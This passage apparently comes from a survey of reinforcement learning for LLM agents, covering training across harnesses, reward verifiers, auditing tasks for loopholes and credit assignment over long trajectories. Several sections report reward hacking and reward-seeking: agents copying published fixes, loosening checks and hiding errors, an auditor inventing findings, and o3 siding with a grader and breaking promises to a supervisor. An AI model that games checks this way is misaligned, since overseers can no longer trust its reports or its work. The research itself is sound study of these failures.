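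Training on all 243 harnesses did worse than training on the balanced 18, even on the test harnesses, which were among the 243. One possible explanation is that the model got too little practice on each harness. The 300 steps contain 4,800 groups of attempts, which is about 267 per harness with 18 harnesses but only 20 with 243. However, each component version gets a third of the practice in both cases, so this explanation works only if the model has to learn whole combinations of components. Another possible explanation is that the model sees less variety within each task, because a task's two harnesses differ in only one component when all 243 are available, rather than two. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

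Bai and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate the models' behaviour in complete trajectories. Training across harnesses improved the ratings most for keeping track of progress, following the imposed workflow and recovering from errors. It helped less with picking out the relevant part of a cluttered tool result.

### Training in the harnesses people use

The 18 harnesses are variations on one simple *white-box* harness, a program whose workings the trainer can see. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw are harder to train in because they may start sub-agents, shorten the history or rewrite a request without reporting it to the trainer. Developers therefore treat them as *black boxes*.

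Yu and colleagues get around this with a proxy, a small program between the harness and the model. The harness sends its requests as usual, and the proxy passes them to the model and records each prompt and response. When the attempt ends, the proxy turns the records into training data and attaches the reward. The trainer needs no information about what the harness was doing. Each attempt does need a time limit, because Codex has no setting for the maximum number of turns and different harnesses count turns differently.

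Kuaishou uses a similar gateway and found that the text a harness exchanges with the model doesn't always convert back into the tokens the model produced, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. In tasks of about 200 turns, roughly 40% of samples contained tokens that differed from the model's own. Since training adjusts the probabilities of tokens, an update on these samples would have adjusted the probabilities of tokens the model never produced. Kuaishou's gateway avoids this by exchanging tokens with the model directly.

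Yu and colleagues used their proxy to compare training in ZeroClaw alone with training in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex, keeping the tasks and method the same. Both models first imitated successful trajectories and then learned by GRPO. The table gives the percentage of ClawEval tasks solved in each harness.

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
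| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Practice in ZeroClaw raised the model's score by 13.5 points there, but by only three to five points in the two harnesses it hadn't seen. Orchard found even less transfer, with imitation in one harness bringing no benefit in another.

The model trained in all three harnesses did far better in Codex. However, it had practised in Codex, so the result shows that training in a harness helps there, not that variety prepares a model for a new one. The ZeroClaw column is the more interesting evidence. The second model divided its practice among several harnesses and still did 2.5 points better in ZeroClaw than the model that had trained nowhere else. (These are the scores of the paper's main model, which elsewhere in the paper also trained in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, so the comparison may really be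 four harnesses against one.)

### Is imitation the problem?

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the sharpest contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning. Its agents build machine-learning models for competition-style problems. Running the code for one of the original problems took over three minutes on average, too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers generated 848 small problems whose code ran in about 14 seconds.

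The researchers trained one version of each Qwen3 model on these problems with GRPO, in a simple harness that alternates reasoning and tool calls. They trained another version to imitate Claude's trajectories on the 60 original problems. They then tested both versions on 62 new problems in two other harnesses, MLE-Agent and AIDE. The table shows how often each version submitted a valid solution, regardless of its quality.

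| Test harness and model | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Agent, 14B | 27.4% | 3.2% | 40.3% |
| MLE-Agent, 30B | 71.0% | 17.7% | 83.9% |
| AIDE, 14B | 74.2% | 62.9% | 75.8% |
| AIDE, 30B | 59.7% | 66.1% | 77.4% |

In MLE-Agent, imitation cut the larger model's valid submissions from 44 of the 62 problems to 11, while reinforcement learning raised them to 52. The difference was much smaller in AIDE, where imitation even helped the larger model. A harness that has few formatting requirements might hide the damage imitation does, though Zhou and colleagues don't test this.

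The way the two methods work may explain this. Imitation makes every token in an example more likely, including those that only follow the harness's conventions. Under GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all eight attempts write their tool calls the same way, the updates to that shared syntax roughly cancel out. Training then mostly changes what distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

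But the experiment isn't a fair test of this idea. The imitating model learned from 60 problems and the other from 848. The reward also gave 0.3 out of 1.0 for producing a valid output file, which is close to what the table measures.

Other results suggest that imitation is not always brittle. When Bai and colleagues trained models in OpenClaw and tested them in Claude Code, imitation averaged 35.1 for the smaller model and 38.1 for the larger one, compared with 33.4 and 36.3 for reinforcement learning in OpenClaw. This comparison used 12,800 recorded trajectories, and both methods had about the same total number of training examples. Both did worse than reinforcement learning in the 18 simple harnesses.

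In another counterexample, an open 9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi became more consistent across harnesses almost entirely through imitation. *MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026) reports the model's scores on SWE-bench Verified in seven harnesses. The original Qwen model scored between 36.4% and 60.6%, depending on the harness. After it imitated trajectories from Xiaomi's larger models, its scores ranged from 58.5% to 65.3%. Reinforcement learning in four harnesses then raised every score, but the gap between the best and worst harness stayed at 6.8 points.

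### Real harnesses or small ones

Companies that train in several harnesses disagree about which kind to use. Kuaishou trains KAT-Coder partly in mini-swe-agent, whose short, simple trajectories give a clear signal about solving the task. It also trains the model in Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, OpenHands and others, because people will run the model in similar harnesses and it must learn to work with a shortened or rearranged history. KAT-Coder's developers argue that the number of harnesses matters less than whether they differ in useful ways, and Bai and colleagues' results support this.

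When preparing trajectories, the KwaiKAT Team also rewrites tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompts. Software tests check whether a bug is fixed, so the same task works under any of these conventions. But the team evaluates KAT-Coder in Claude Code, one of the harnesses used in training, so the benchmark scores are not evidence that this variety helps the model work in new harnesses.

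Xiaomi considered training in production harnesses but decided against it. These harnesses contain many instructions that don't affect whether the task succeeds. If the reward measures only success, the model can learn to ignore these instructions, much as the airline agents trained on complete replies stopped waiting for the customer's "yes". The parts of a production harness also depend on each other, so a developer can't easily change one, such as the memory, without affecting the others.

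Xiaomi instead built what it calls mini-harnesses, which all start from the same minimal loop and let developers swap the system prompt, tools and context management independently. For programming, the company trained in four mini-harnesses and tested in Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent. During training, the average score in these three unseen harnesses rose from about 50% to 66% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. The gap between scores in familiar and unseen harnesses also narrowed.

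This shows that skills learned in small harnesses transfer to the ones people use. Xiaomi doesn't report an equivalent run in a single small harness, so we can't tell whether four were necessary. The smaller model's results suggest the transfer is incomplete. On Xiaomi's own programming test, reinforcement learning in four mini-harnesses raised the model's average score by 7.4 points in those four and by 3.9 points in the three it hadn't been trained in.

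None of these experiments compares many real harnesses with many small ones on the same tasks and budget. Bai and colleagues found that training on small harnesses prepared agents for Claude Code better than training on OpenClaw did, but they used 18 small harnesses and only one real one. Small harnesses are easier to control and to vary systematically, while real ones include complications that a developer might not think to add.

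A company that ships its model inside its own harness has less reason to train it in several. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, varied training gave no advantage in the original harness, and a single harness is simpler to maintain. The case for training in one harness is weaker if customers can also run the model in their own software, or if the company keeps changing its harness. An update that renamed the tools or shortened the memory would give the model a harness it hadn't trained in.

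## Rewards that check what the agent did

Whichever harness the agent uses, the verifier has to check whether the agent did the job. Comparing the agent's final message with a reference answer isn't enough, because the message can report a change that never happened. Comparing its tool calls with a stored list of correct ones is not much better. This can fail an agent for searching for flights before it reads the reservation, though either order works, and it can pass an agent that makes every call on the list but also cancels the customer's return flight.

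### Four ways to check a booking

A *test* is code that checks particular facts, such as whether reservation 1042 is on a flight that leaves after 11 on 21 May. A *state comparison*, the method in τ-bench, compares the whole final database with a stored goal. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, and a language model usually reads the trajectory to judge whether it meets them. A *ranking* compares several attempts at the same task and gives more credit to the better ones. The table shows how each method would treat five attempts. It assumes that the stored goal has the customer on the 1 p.m. flight and that the 3 p.m. flight would suit her equally well.

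| What the agent did | Tests | State comparison | Rubric | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved her to the 1 p.m. flight after a yes | Pass | Pass | Full marks | Top |
| Moved her to the 3 p.m. flight after a yes | Pass | Fail | Full marks | Joint top |
| Moved her to the 1 p.m. flight without asking | Pass | Pass | Zero, if it forbids this | Lower |
| Made the right change but cancelled her return flight | Pass, unless a test covers the return flight | Fail | Depends on the criteria | Lower |
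| Said it had moved her but changed nothing | Fail | Fail | Perhaps partial credit | Bottom |

State comparison catches unwanted changes that nobody predicted, but it works only when a task has a single correct outcome. Tests accept any suitable outcome but miss problems their writer didn't think of. Neither method detects when an agent skips a confirmation, because skipping it doesn't change the database.

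A rubric can cover the conversation as well as the result. In SynthAgent, the system that trains agents on requests with missing details, Lyu and colleagues have a model score each trajectory $\tau$ with

$$R(\tau) = I(\tau)\,\frac{N(\tau) + Q(\tau)}{2}$$

Here $N$ is the share of subgoals the agent completed and $Q$ is the share of necessary questions it asked. $I$ is 0 if the agent did anything forbidden and 1 otherwise. The subgoals come from trajectories in which stronger models carried out the task, and an agent can reach them by several routes.

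Suppose the booking has four subgoals (read the reservation, search 21 May, find a flight after 11, make the change) and two necessary questions, about times and payment. An agent that completes all four subgoals but asks only about times scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. An agent that asks both questions and completes every subgoal except the change scores (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. Partial credit gives a weak agent something to learn from, but here it ranks an agent that never changed the booking above one that did.

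Xiaomi avoids this in some of its programming tasks by multiplying the scores together. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a reward of $R_{\text{test}} \cdot S_{\text{solution}} \cdot S_{\text{behaviour}}$, where the first term is 1 or 0 and the other two are rubric scores for the code and for how the agent worked, so a failed attempt always gets zero. Xiaomi uses this reward on tasks that the model usually passes, where every attempt in a group would otherwise often get the same reward.

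For its other programming tasks, Xiaomi mostly relies on ranking. When some attempts in a group pass the tests and some fail, a grading agent examines all of them together. It compares the passing solutions on qualities such as how well the approach suits the problem, whether the changes are as small as they could be, and whether they affect anything outside the task. Each passing attempt gets a quality factor $f_i$ of at most 1, which changes its advantage to

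$$A_i' = \lambda f_i A_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_j A_j}{\sum_j f_j A_j}$$

The sums run over the passing attempts, and $A_i$ is the reward minus the group's mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts at the booking succeed, each starts with an advantage of 0.75. Say one asked about times straight away ($f = 1$) and the other first offered a string of early flights ($f = 0.5$). Then $\lambda$ is 1.5/1.125, or about 1.33, and the advantages become 1.0 and 0.5. The total is still 1.5, so the ranking moves credit between the successes without adding any, and the six failures stay at −0.25. (In practice Xiaomi also caps $\lambda$ and recentres the group.)

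Xiaomi trained its smaller V2.6 model on programming tasks with and without this ranking. The pass rate kept rising with the ranking, and the number of turns stayed roughly level. Without it, attempts grew rapidly longer until many hit the length limit, which made it hard to keep improving the pass rate. Separate audits found that models trained without the ranking increasingly hid errors or loosened checks to pass the tests. But ranking isn't cheap, since grading took about $330,000, or 12.7%, of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

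Comparing attempts also seems harder to game than scoring them one at a time. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they scored each investigation separately, the model learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target gave a more robust reward. They still had to include targets with nothing to find to keep the model from raising too many false alarms.

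However, a ranking only compares attempts with each other. If all eight agents change the flight without asking, the top-ranked attempt still has that fault. This is a good reason to combine ranking with tests or a rubric, as Xiaomi does.

### What one wrong reward does

A verifier makes a *false positive* when it rewards an attempt that didn't do what the task required, and a *false negative* when it withholds the reward from an attempt that did. The table shows how one error of each kind changes the GRPO advantages in a group of eight attempts, two of which really succeed.

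| Attempts | No error | One failure rewarded | One success rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes judged correctly | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| The misjudged attempt | – | +1.29 (should be −0.58) | −0.38 (should be +1.73) |
| Failures judged correctly | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

With the false positive, training reinforces the bad attempt as strongly as the two good ones, and it penalizes the correctly marked failures more. The problem is worse when all eight attempts fail. The model would learn nothing from this group if the verifier were correct, but a single false positive gets an advantage of +2.65 and is the only attempt that training reinforces.

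False positives do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts and never rejects a correct one. On a task the model solves half the time, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. On a task it solves 5% of the time, 28% are wrong, and at 1% it's 66%. A developer who makes tasks harder without improving the verifier therefore trains the model on a larger share of wrong attempts.

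Random errors in a test mostly add noise over many groups, because a test that sometimes passes by chance doesn't favour any particular behaviour. But if the test wrongly rewards something the agent does, training will make the agent do it more. *Reward hacking* usually starts this way. The policy doesn't have to intend to cheat, because GRPO can reinforce a single lucky attempt. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested this with four games that each contained a deliberate loophole, and the models often learned to exploit it without being told to.

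### How Xiaomi checks its tasks

*MiMo-V2.6* describes in unusual detail how a developer looks for such errors. The first check for a programming task uses the *reference fix*, a known correct solution. Before the fix is applied, the tests for the bug must fail and all other tests must pass. Afterwards, every test must pass. In the airline example, the equivalent check would confirm that the verifier rejects the untouched database and accepts one with the correct booking.

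Xiaomi requires these results to stay the same over eight reruns, which removes the least reliable tests. A test that fails at random 20% of the time has only a 17% chance of passing eight times in a row, but one that fails 5% of the time has a 66% chance, so some unreliable tests will remain.

Next, a coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent receives the task description, the reference fix, and the code, test results and full logs from all four attempts. It first works out what a correct solution needs and whether the tests check for it. It then judges each attempt for itself and compares its verdict with the reward. The tests may be too loose if they reward a solution the auditor judges wrong, or too strict if they fail to reward one it judges right. Xiaomi reviews the tasks where the verdict and the reward disagree.

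This is the only check described so far that can find a correct solution the tests reject. But the auditor is a model that can be wrong, and four attempts are a small sample. If an agent finds a loophole in 1% of attempts, all four will miss it 96% of the time.

Xiaomi therefore also searches for loopholes. In repair tasks, agents repeatedly cheated by finding and copying a published fix. Xiaomi removes traces of the solution from each environment, cuts off network access, and then has a dedicated agent try to earn the reward by cheating. This agent found many ways to cheat that had never come up in training. Xiaomi fixed the loopholes and ran the agent again, repeating this until it could no longer cheat in any of the environments.

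Xiaomi uses similar checks for office-style tasks with rubrics. It has several models judge the same items and treats disagreement as a sign that an item is ambiguous. It also writes solutions that look right but don't complete the task, to test whether they pass the rubric, and adds checks for unintended changes to unrelated files and records.

The audits continue during training, because a model that has improved may find shortcuts the screening missed. When the ranking agent confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, it sets the reward to zero before the program calculates the group's advantages. In the false-positive example above, this would restore the values in the first column of the table.

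Xiaomi reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run, but this figure includes only detected cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. A falling rate of confirmed cases could therefore mean that the model is cheating less or that it is hiding its cheating better.

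Instead, they let the model learn from the detected cases but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments this also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

### Validating public tasks

Researchers outside large companies mostly train on public tasks, and many of these have faulty verifiers. In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* released 23 collections containing about 365,000 agent tasks in a common format. Prime Intellect, which sells computing infrastructure for training, checked several of the programming collections much as Xiaomi does, by running the verifier with and without the reference fix. It retried failures up to ten times to tell unreliable tasks from broken ones.

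| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Some of the discarded tasks gave full reward to an agent that changed nothing. Others relied on a network connection or on software that no longer ran. The losses in SWE-rebench-V2 include whole programming languages whose environments were broken, so the 20% reflects the difficulty of keeping old software running more than badly written tests. The headline total of 365,000 still includes all 32,079 SWE-rebench-V2 tasks, and some other collections hadn't yet been validated.

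About 137,600 of the 365,000 tasks are search questions. Each consists of a question and a way to score the answer, and the harness has to supply the search tool. More than a third of what Prime Intellect calls "environments" are therefore question-answer data.

These checks can't find tests that are too strict. Programming tasks often come from a change that a real project accepted, along with the tests its developers wrote for that change. These tests may require an error message to have exact wording. An agent that fixes the bug but words the message differently gets no reward, while the reference fix passes by definition. Prime Intellect regards these cases as noise that punishes correct work and is developing a model-based judge to reduce them. Xiaomi's four-attempt audit addresses the same problem.

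Prime Intellect has also seen agents in its own training runs exploit sharing a machine with the verifier. It now keeps the grading material off the machine until the attempt is over. It calls this a mitigation rather than a guarantee, and plans to move the grading to a separate machine.

### Learning to please the grader

A model that never exploits a faulty test may still be behaving well only because it believes good behaviour earns the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't require such beliefs, since a model can cheat out of narrow habit without representing a grader at all.

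One of their examples comes from a late training stage of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Behaviour in ordinary training can't reveal this, since the grader and the developer usually want the same thing. Telling the model about a grader in the prompt isn't reliable either, because a capable model may recognize the test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which graders prefer one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If $f$ is the first style, the measure is

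$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes } f)$$

and in both cases the user wants the opposite of what the grader wants. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict is essential. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might assume that users shared it.

The researchers applied this to several stages of one o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew as training went on. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against the company's leadership instead, so it is unlikely that the later models had simply become more responsive to documents in general.

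The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, and then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool.

| Stage of o3 training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
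| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the other model when it expected honesty to be rewarded, but much less honest when it expected finishing the task to be rewarded. Testing it only in the first case would have given a developer a very misleading impression of its honesty.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking also appear to be linked. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests showed an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Kimi K2.5 changed far less after similar training, and Redwood had judged that it absorbed the cheating less deeply.

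This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during one company's training run, but the effect may not be general. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to say why the results differed.

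### Does variety make reward-seeking more likely?

A trait can spread in training even if no verifier checks for it. Suppose four of the eight agents in the booking group with two successes begin by apologizing, and both successful agents happen to be among those four. The average advantage is +0.58 for the attempts with an apology and −0.58 for those without, so this update makes apologies more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population, also describes this process. Its estimates closely matched the changes they measured in models trained with GRPO.

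*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar rule to predict the effects of training. In each batch, the push towards a behaviour is proportional to $p\bar{A}$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that show it and $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage. A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first, even if its average advantage is high. The developers fitted one constant on a single run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

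The variety of environments affects how often training reinforces each strategy. If a training run has 10,000 groups of attempts spread evenly across 10 environments, a strategy that works in only one environment can earn reward in about 1,000 groups. With 1,000 environments, it can earn reward in about 10. A strategy that works in every environment, such as working out what the grader rewards, can earn reward in all 10,000 groups either way.

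*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy mathematical model. In it, the less likely an AI is to think about reward at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over, but enough variety can always produce that result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

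Højmark and colleagues' results don't test that prediction, because they compared earlier and later stages of one run, and the later stages had just had more training. The prediction also applies to good general strategies, such as reading the rules before acting or checking that a change went through, which gain from variety for the same reason. The agents trained in many environments or harnesses did get better at unfamiliar tasks.

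Which strategy gains more should depend partly on how accurate the verifiers are. When a verifier is wrong, an agent that aims at the grader gets more reward than one that aims at the task, and if a thousand generated environments share the same fault, the agent can exploit it in all of them. When every verifier is right, the two agents get the same reward, so accurate rewards neither favor nor penalize reward-seeking. To test the prediction directly, one could train copies of one model on ten environments and on a thousand, with equal computation and equally reliable verifiers, and then measure the grader gap in each.

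## Learning from long trajectories

Even a verifier that judges every booking correctly can provide little information about how to make one. It returns a single number for an attempt that may contain hundreds of turns, and GRPO applies that number to all of them. If one attempt in a group of two succeeds in moving the flight, every turn has an advantage of +1 in the successful attempt and −1 in the failed one.

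| Turn | Successful attempt (+1 for every turn) | Failed attempt (−1 for every turn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the reservation | Reads the reservation |
| 2 | Searches 12 May by mistake | Searches 21 May |
| 3 | Searches 21 May | Asks which times suit her |
| 4 | Offers a 6 a.m. flight, which she refuses | Offers the 1 p.m. flight and gets a yes |
| 5 | Offers the 1 p.m. flight and gets a yes | Makes the change but charges the wrong card |
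| 6 | Makes the change and charges the right card | – |

This update makes the agent more likely to search the wrong date and less likely to ask about times. Reading the reservation gets +1 once and −1 once, so the agent learns almost nothing about whether to do it.

Such mistakes eventually average out, because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, but this can take many attempts. Suppose half of all attempts include a certain step. If the step raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 100 attempts. If it raises the chance from 47.5% to 52.5%, reaching the same threshold takes about 1,600 attempts. In a task with a hundred turns, most steps probably have small effects, and each attempt is slow and expensive. This problem remains even with better tasks and environments, and it gets worse as tasks get longer.

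### Giving turns their own credit

One remedy is to compare actions that agents took in the same situation. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO, which searches a group of attempts for points where the environment was in exactly the same state. It pools the actions taken there and scores each one by the discounted reward that followed:

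$$A^S_t = \frac{\gamma^{T-t}R - \bar G}{F}$$

Here $R$ is the attempt's final reward, $T-t$ is the number of turns left, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. $\bar G$ is the pool's average, and $F$ is either the pool's standard deviation or 1. GiGPO combines this score with the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a page of search results in the simulated shop WebShop. One agent opens the second item, finds that it is wrong, goes back, and opens the first item, which is right. Another agent clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the first agent buys the right item one turn after opening it. Then the discounted reward is 0.86 for opening the wrong item, 0.95 for opening the right one, and 0 for going to the next page. With $F = 1$, their advantages are about +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60.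 The ranking is sensible, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered.

GiGPO needs no extra attempts and almost no extra computation, but it depends on agents returning to identical states, which happens often on web pages and rarely in conversations. STAGPO, the method for users who leave out details, instead groups turns according to the agent's own notes. Comparisons are also noisy when a pool contains only two or three actions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the balance between whole-attempt and single-step credit from turn to turn, based on how improbable the model's response was.

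A learned critic, as in PPO, predicts the final reward at each turn, so it doesn't need repeated states. A turn gets credit if the prediction rises. If the critic predicts a 50% chance that the booking will succeed before the agent asks about times and 70% afterwards, the question gets a credit of about +0.2. This requires a critic that can judge an unfinished attempt. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026) point out in *WEIR* that in a common setting without discounting, the critic's training target at every turn is the attempt's final reward. The critic therefore has to learn from many noisy examples which situations are promising.

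Zhu and colleagues trained the same models with all three methods. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts, with the full turn limit.

| Task | 4B, GRPO | 4B, GiGPO | 4B, PPO | 8B, GRPO | 8B, GiGPO | 8B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 72.4 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 71.5 | 85.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 59.0 | 58.8 | 55.0 | 66.5 | 58.7 | 64.8 |
| BFCL | 30.2 | 31.3 | 33.4 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
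| InterCode-SQL | 46.0 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 49.4 | 45.6 | 45.0 |

With the larger model, GiGPO did worse than plain GRPO on all four tasks. The critic helped in FrozenLake and BFCL but hurt in programming and database work. These results are much less favourable to finer credit assignment than those of Feng and colleagues, who found GiGPO ahead of GRPO by more than 12 points in the household tasks of ALFWorld and 9 in WebShop.

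Some turns can be checked on their own. ToolVerse scores each request in a conversation separately, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes a narrower check for malformed tool calls. In a successful attempt, the tokens of a malformed call get no credit, and in a failed one they get a larger penalty than the other tokens. The check catches a call with invalid arguments but not a well-formed search for the wrong date.

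For questions with known answers, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found a way to reward progress without a judge or a critic. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has read so far. If $d_k$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls (plus a small constant), the next call earns

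$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Suppose $d$ starts at 4. A search that lowers it to 2 gets a reward of +0.69, a pointless search gets 0, and a misleading page that then raises it from 2 to 3 gets −0.41. The sum depends only on the first and last values of $d$, so an agent can't increase it with extra searches that leave the final value unchanged. In practice, Tao and colleagues also pass some credit back to earlier turns, because a search may do no more than list the link that the agent opens next. This weakens the guarantee that extra searches won't increase the total reward.

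With no imitation stage, this training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. Both gains are measured from the untrained model, so they include the whole benefit of reinforcement learning. The method needs a short reference answer, which is available for search questions but not for tasks like booking a flight. Question-answer data therefore has an advantage, because the same answer can be used to check the final result and to score the steps towards it.

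*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) observes that methods for assigning finer-grained credit often depend on repeated states, learned estimators or outside judges. An exact signal can help a lot. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded each FrozenLake move by its true value, the agent held up much better under short turn limits. They had no such measure for BFCL, where neither GiGPO nor PPO helped much under short limits.

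Developers may also not need to assign credit to individual parts of an attempt if they can run enough attempts. In its run, Xiaomi penalized faulty turns but otherwise applied each attempt's advantage equally to all the tokens the model wrote, and its models still improved throughout training.

### Learning from the environment's responses

Ordinary agentic reinforcement learning makes little direct use of what the tools return. The model reads the results, but the update applies only to tokens that the model wrote. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, add two exercises based on the same attempts. In one, the model predicts the next observation from the current one and its action. In the other, it sees two consecutive observations and names the action that came between them. The total loss is

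$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_{\text{SP}}L_{\text{SP}} + \lambda_{\text{ID}}L_{\text{ID}}$$

where SP stands for state prediction and ID for inverse dynamics, the task of naming the action. Both weights start at 0.2 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for a 7-billion-parameter one, then decline to zero so that the reward dominates by the end. The exercises need no new attempts and only one extra pass through the model per update.

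The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with EnvRL | 77.4% | 67.0% | 80.4% | 68.6% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 67.4% | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO with EnvRL | 91.8% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 76.3% |

The scores rose in every case, but the larger model's gains are mostly within the variation between runs. The ablations are also a little odd, because each exercise gave most of the benefit by itself in WebShop but did little alone in ALFWorld. There, GRPO scored 73.5% with only state prediction and 71.9% with only inverse dynamics.

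The method relies on much of the environment's response being predictable. A model can learn that opening a fridge reveals its contents, or that a booking tool returns a confirmation, but it can't learn to predict which flights will have seats. Still, only interaction provides this training signal, because a static question returns no response.

### How many turns to allow

A developer can also make credit easier to assign by limiting the number of turns. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with different limits. The agent allowed up to 10 turns improved quickly and then collapsed, while the one allowed up to 5 trained stably but plateaued. Their schedule, ScalingInter, starts with a low limit and raises it in stages, so that the agent learns short solutions before it has enough turns to explore aimlessly.

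They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B in five environments, with no imitation stage.

| Environment | Untrained | Ordinary training | ScalingInter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Deep Search (questions) | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
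| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

ScalingInter did better each time, though most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Judging by the percentages, WebArena had only about 50 test tasks and TextCraft 100, so the gain in each is two tasks. The larger SciWorld gain is better evidence. Xi and colleagues show the collapse only in the search environment, and ten turns is short for a programming agent.

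BudgetMix, from Zhu and colleagues, includes short turn limits throughout training. For each group of attempts, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. All attempts in a group have the same limit, so GRPO compares them fairly. The prompt states how many turns remain, and an unfinished attempt earns no reward. Ordinary training mostly improves an agent's ability to recover from mistakes, which it can't rely on when it has only one submission left.

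The table shows the effect of adding BudgetMix to GRPO, again as the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Task | 4B model, quarter of limit | 4B model, full limit | 8B model, quarter of limit | 8B model, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 28.7 → 37.6 | 72.4 → 73.5 | 31.9 → 40.8 | 78.0 → 79.6 |
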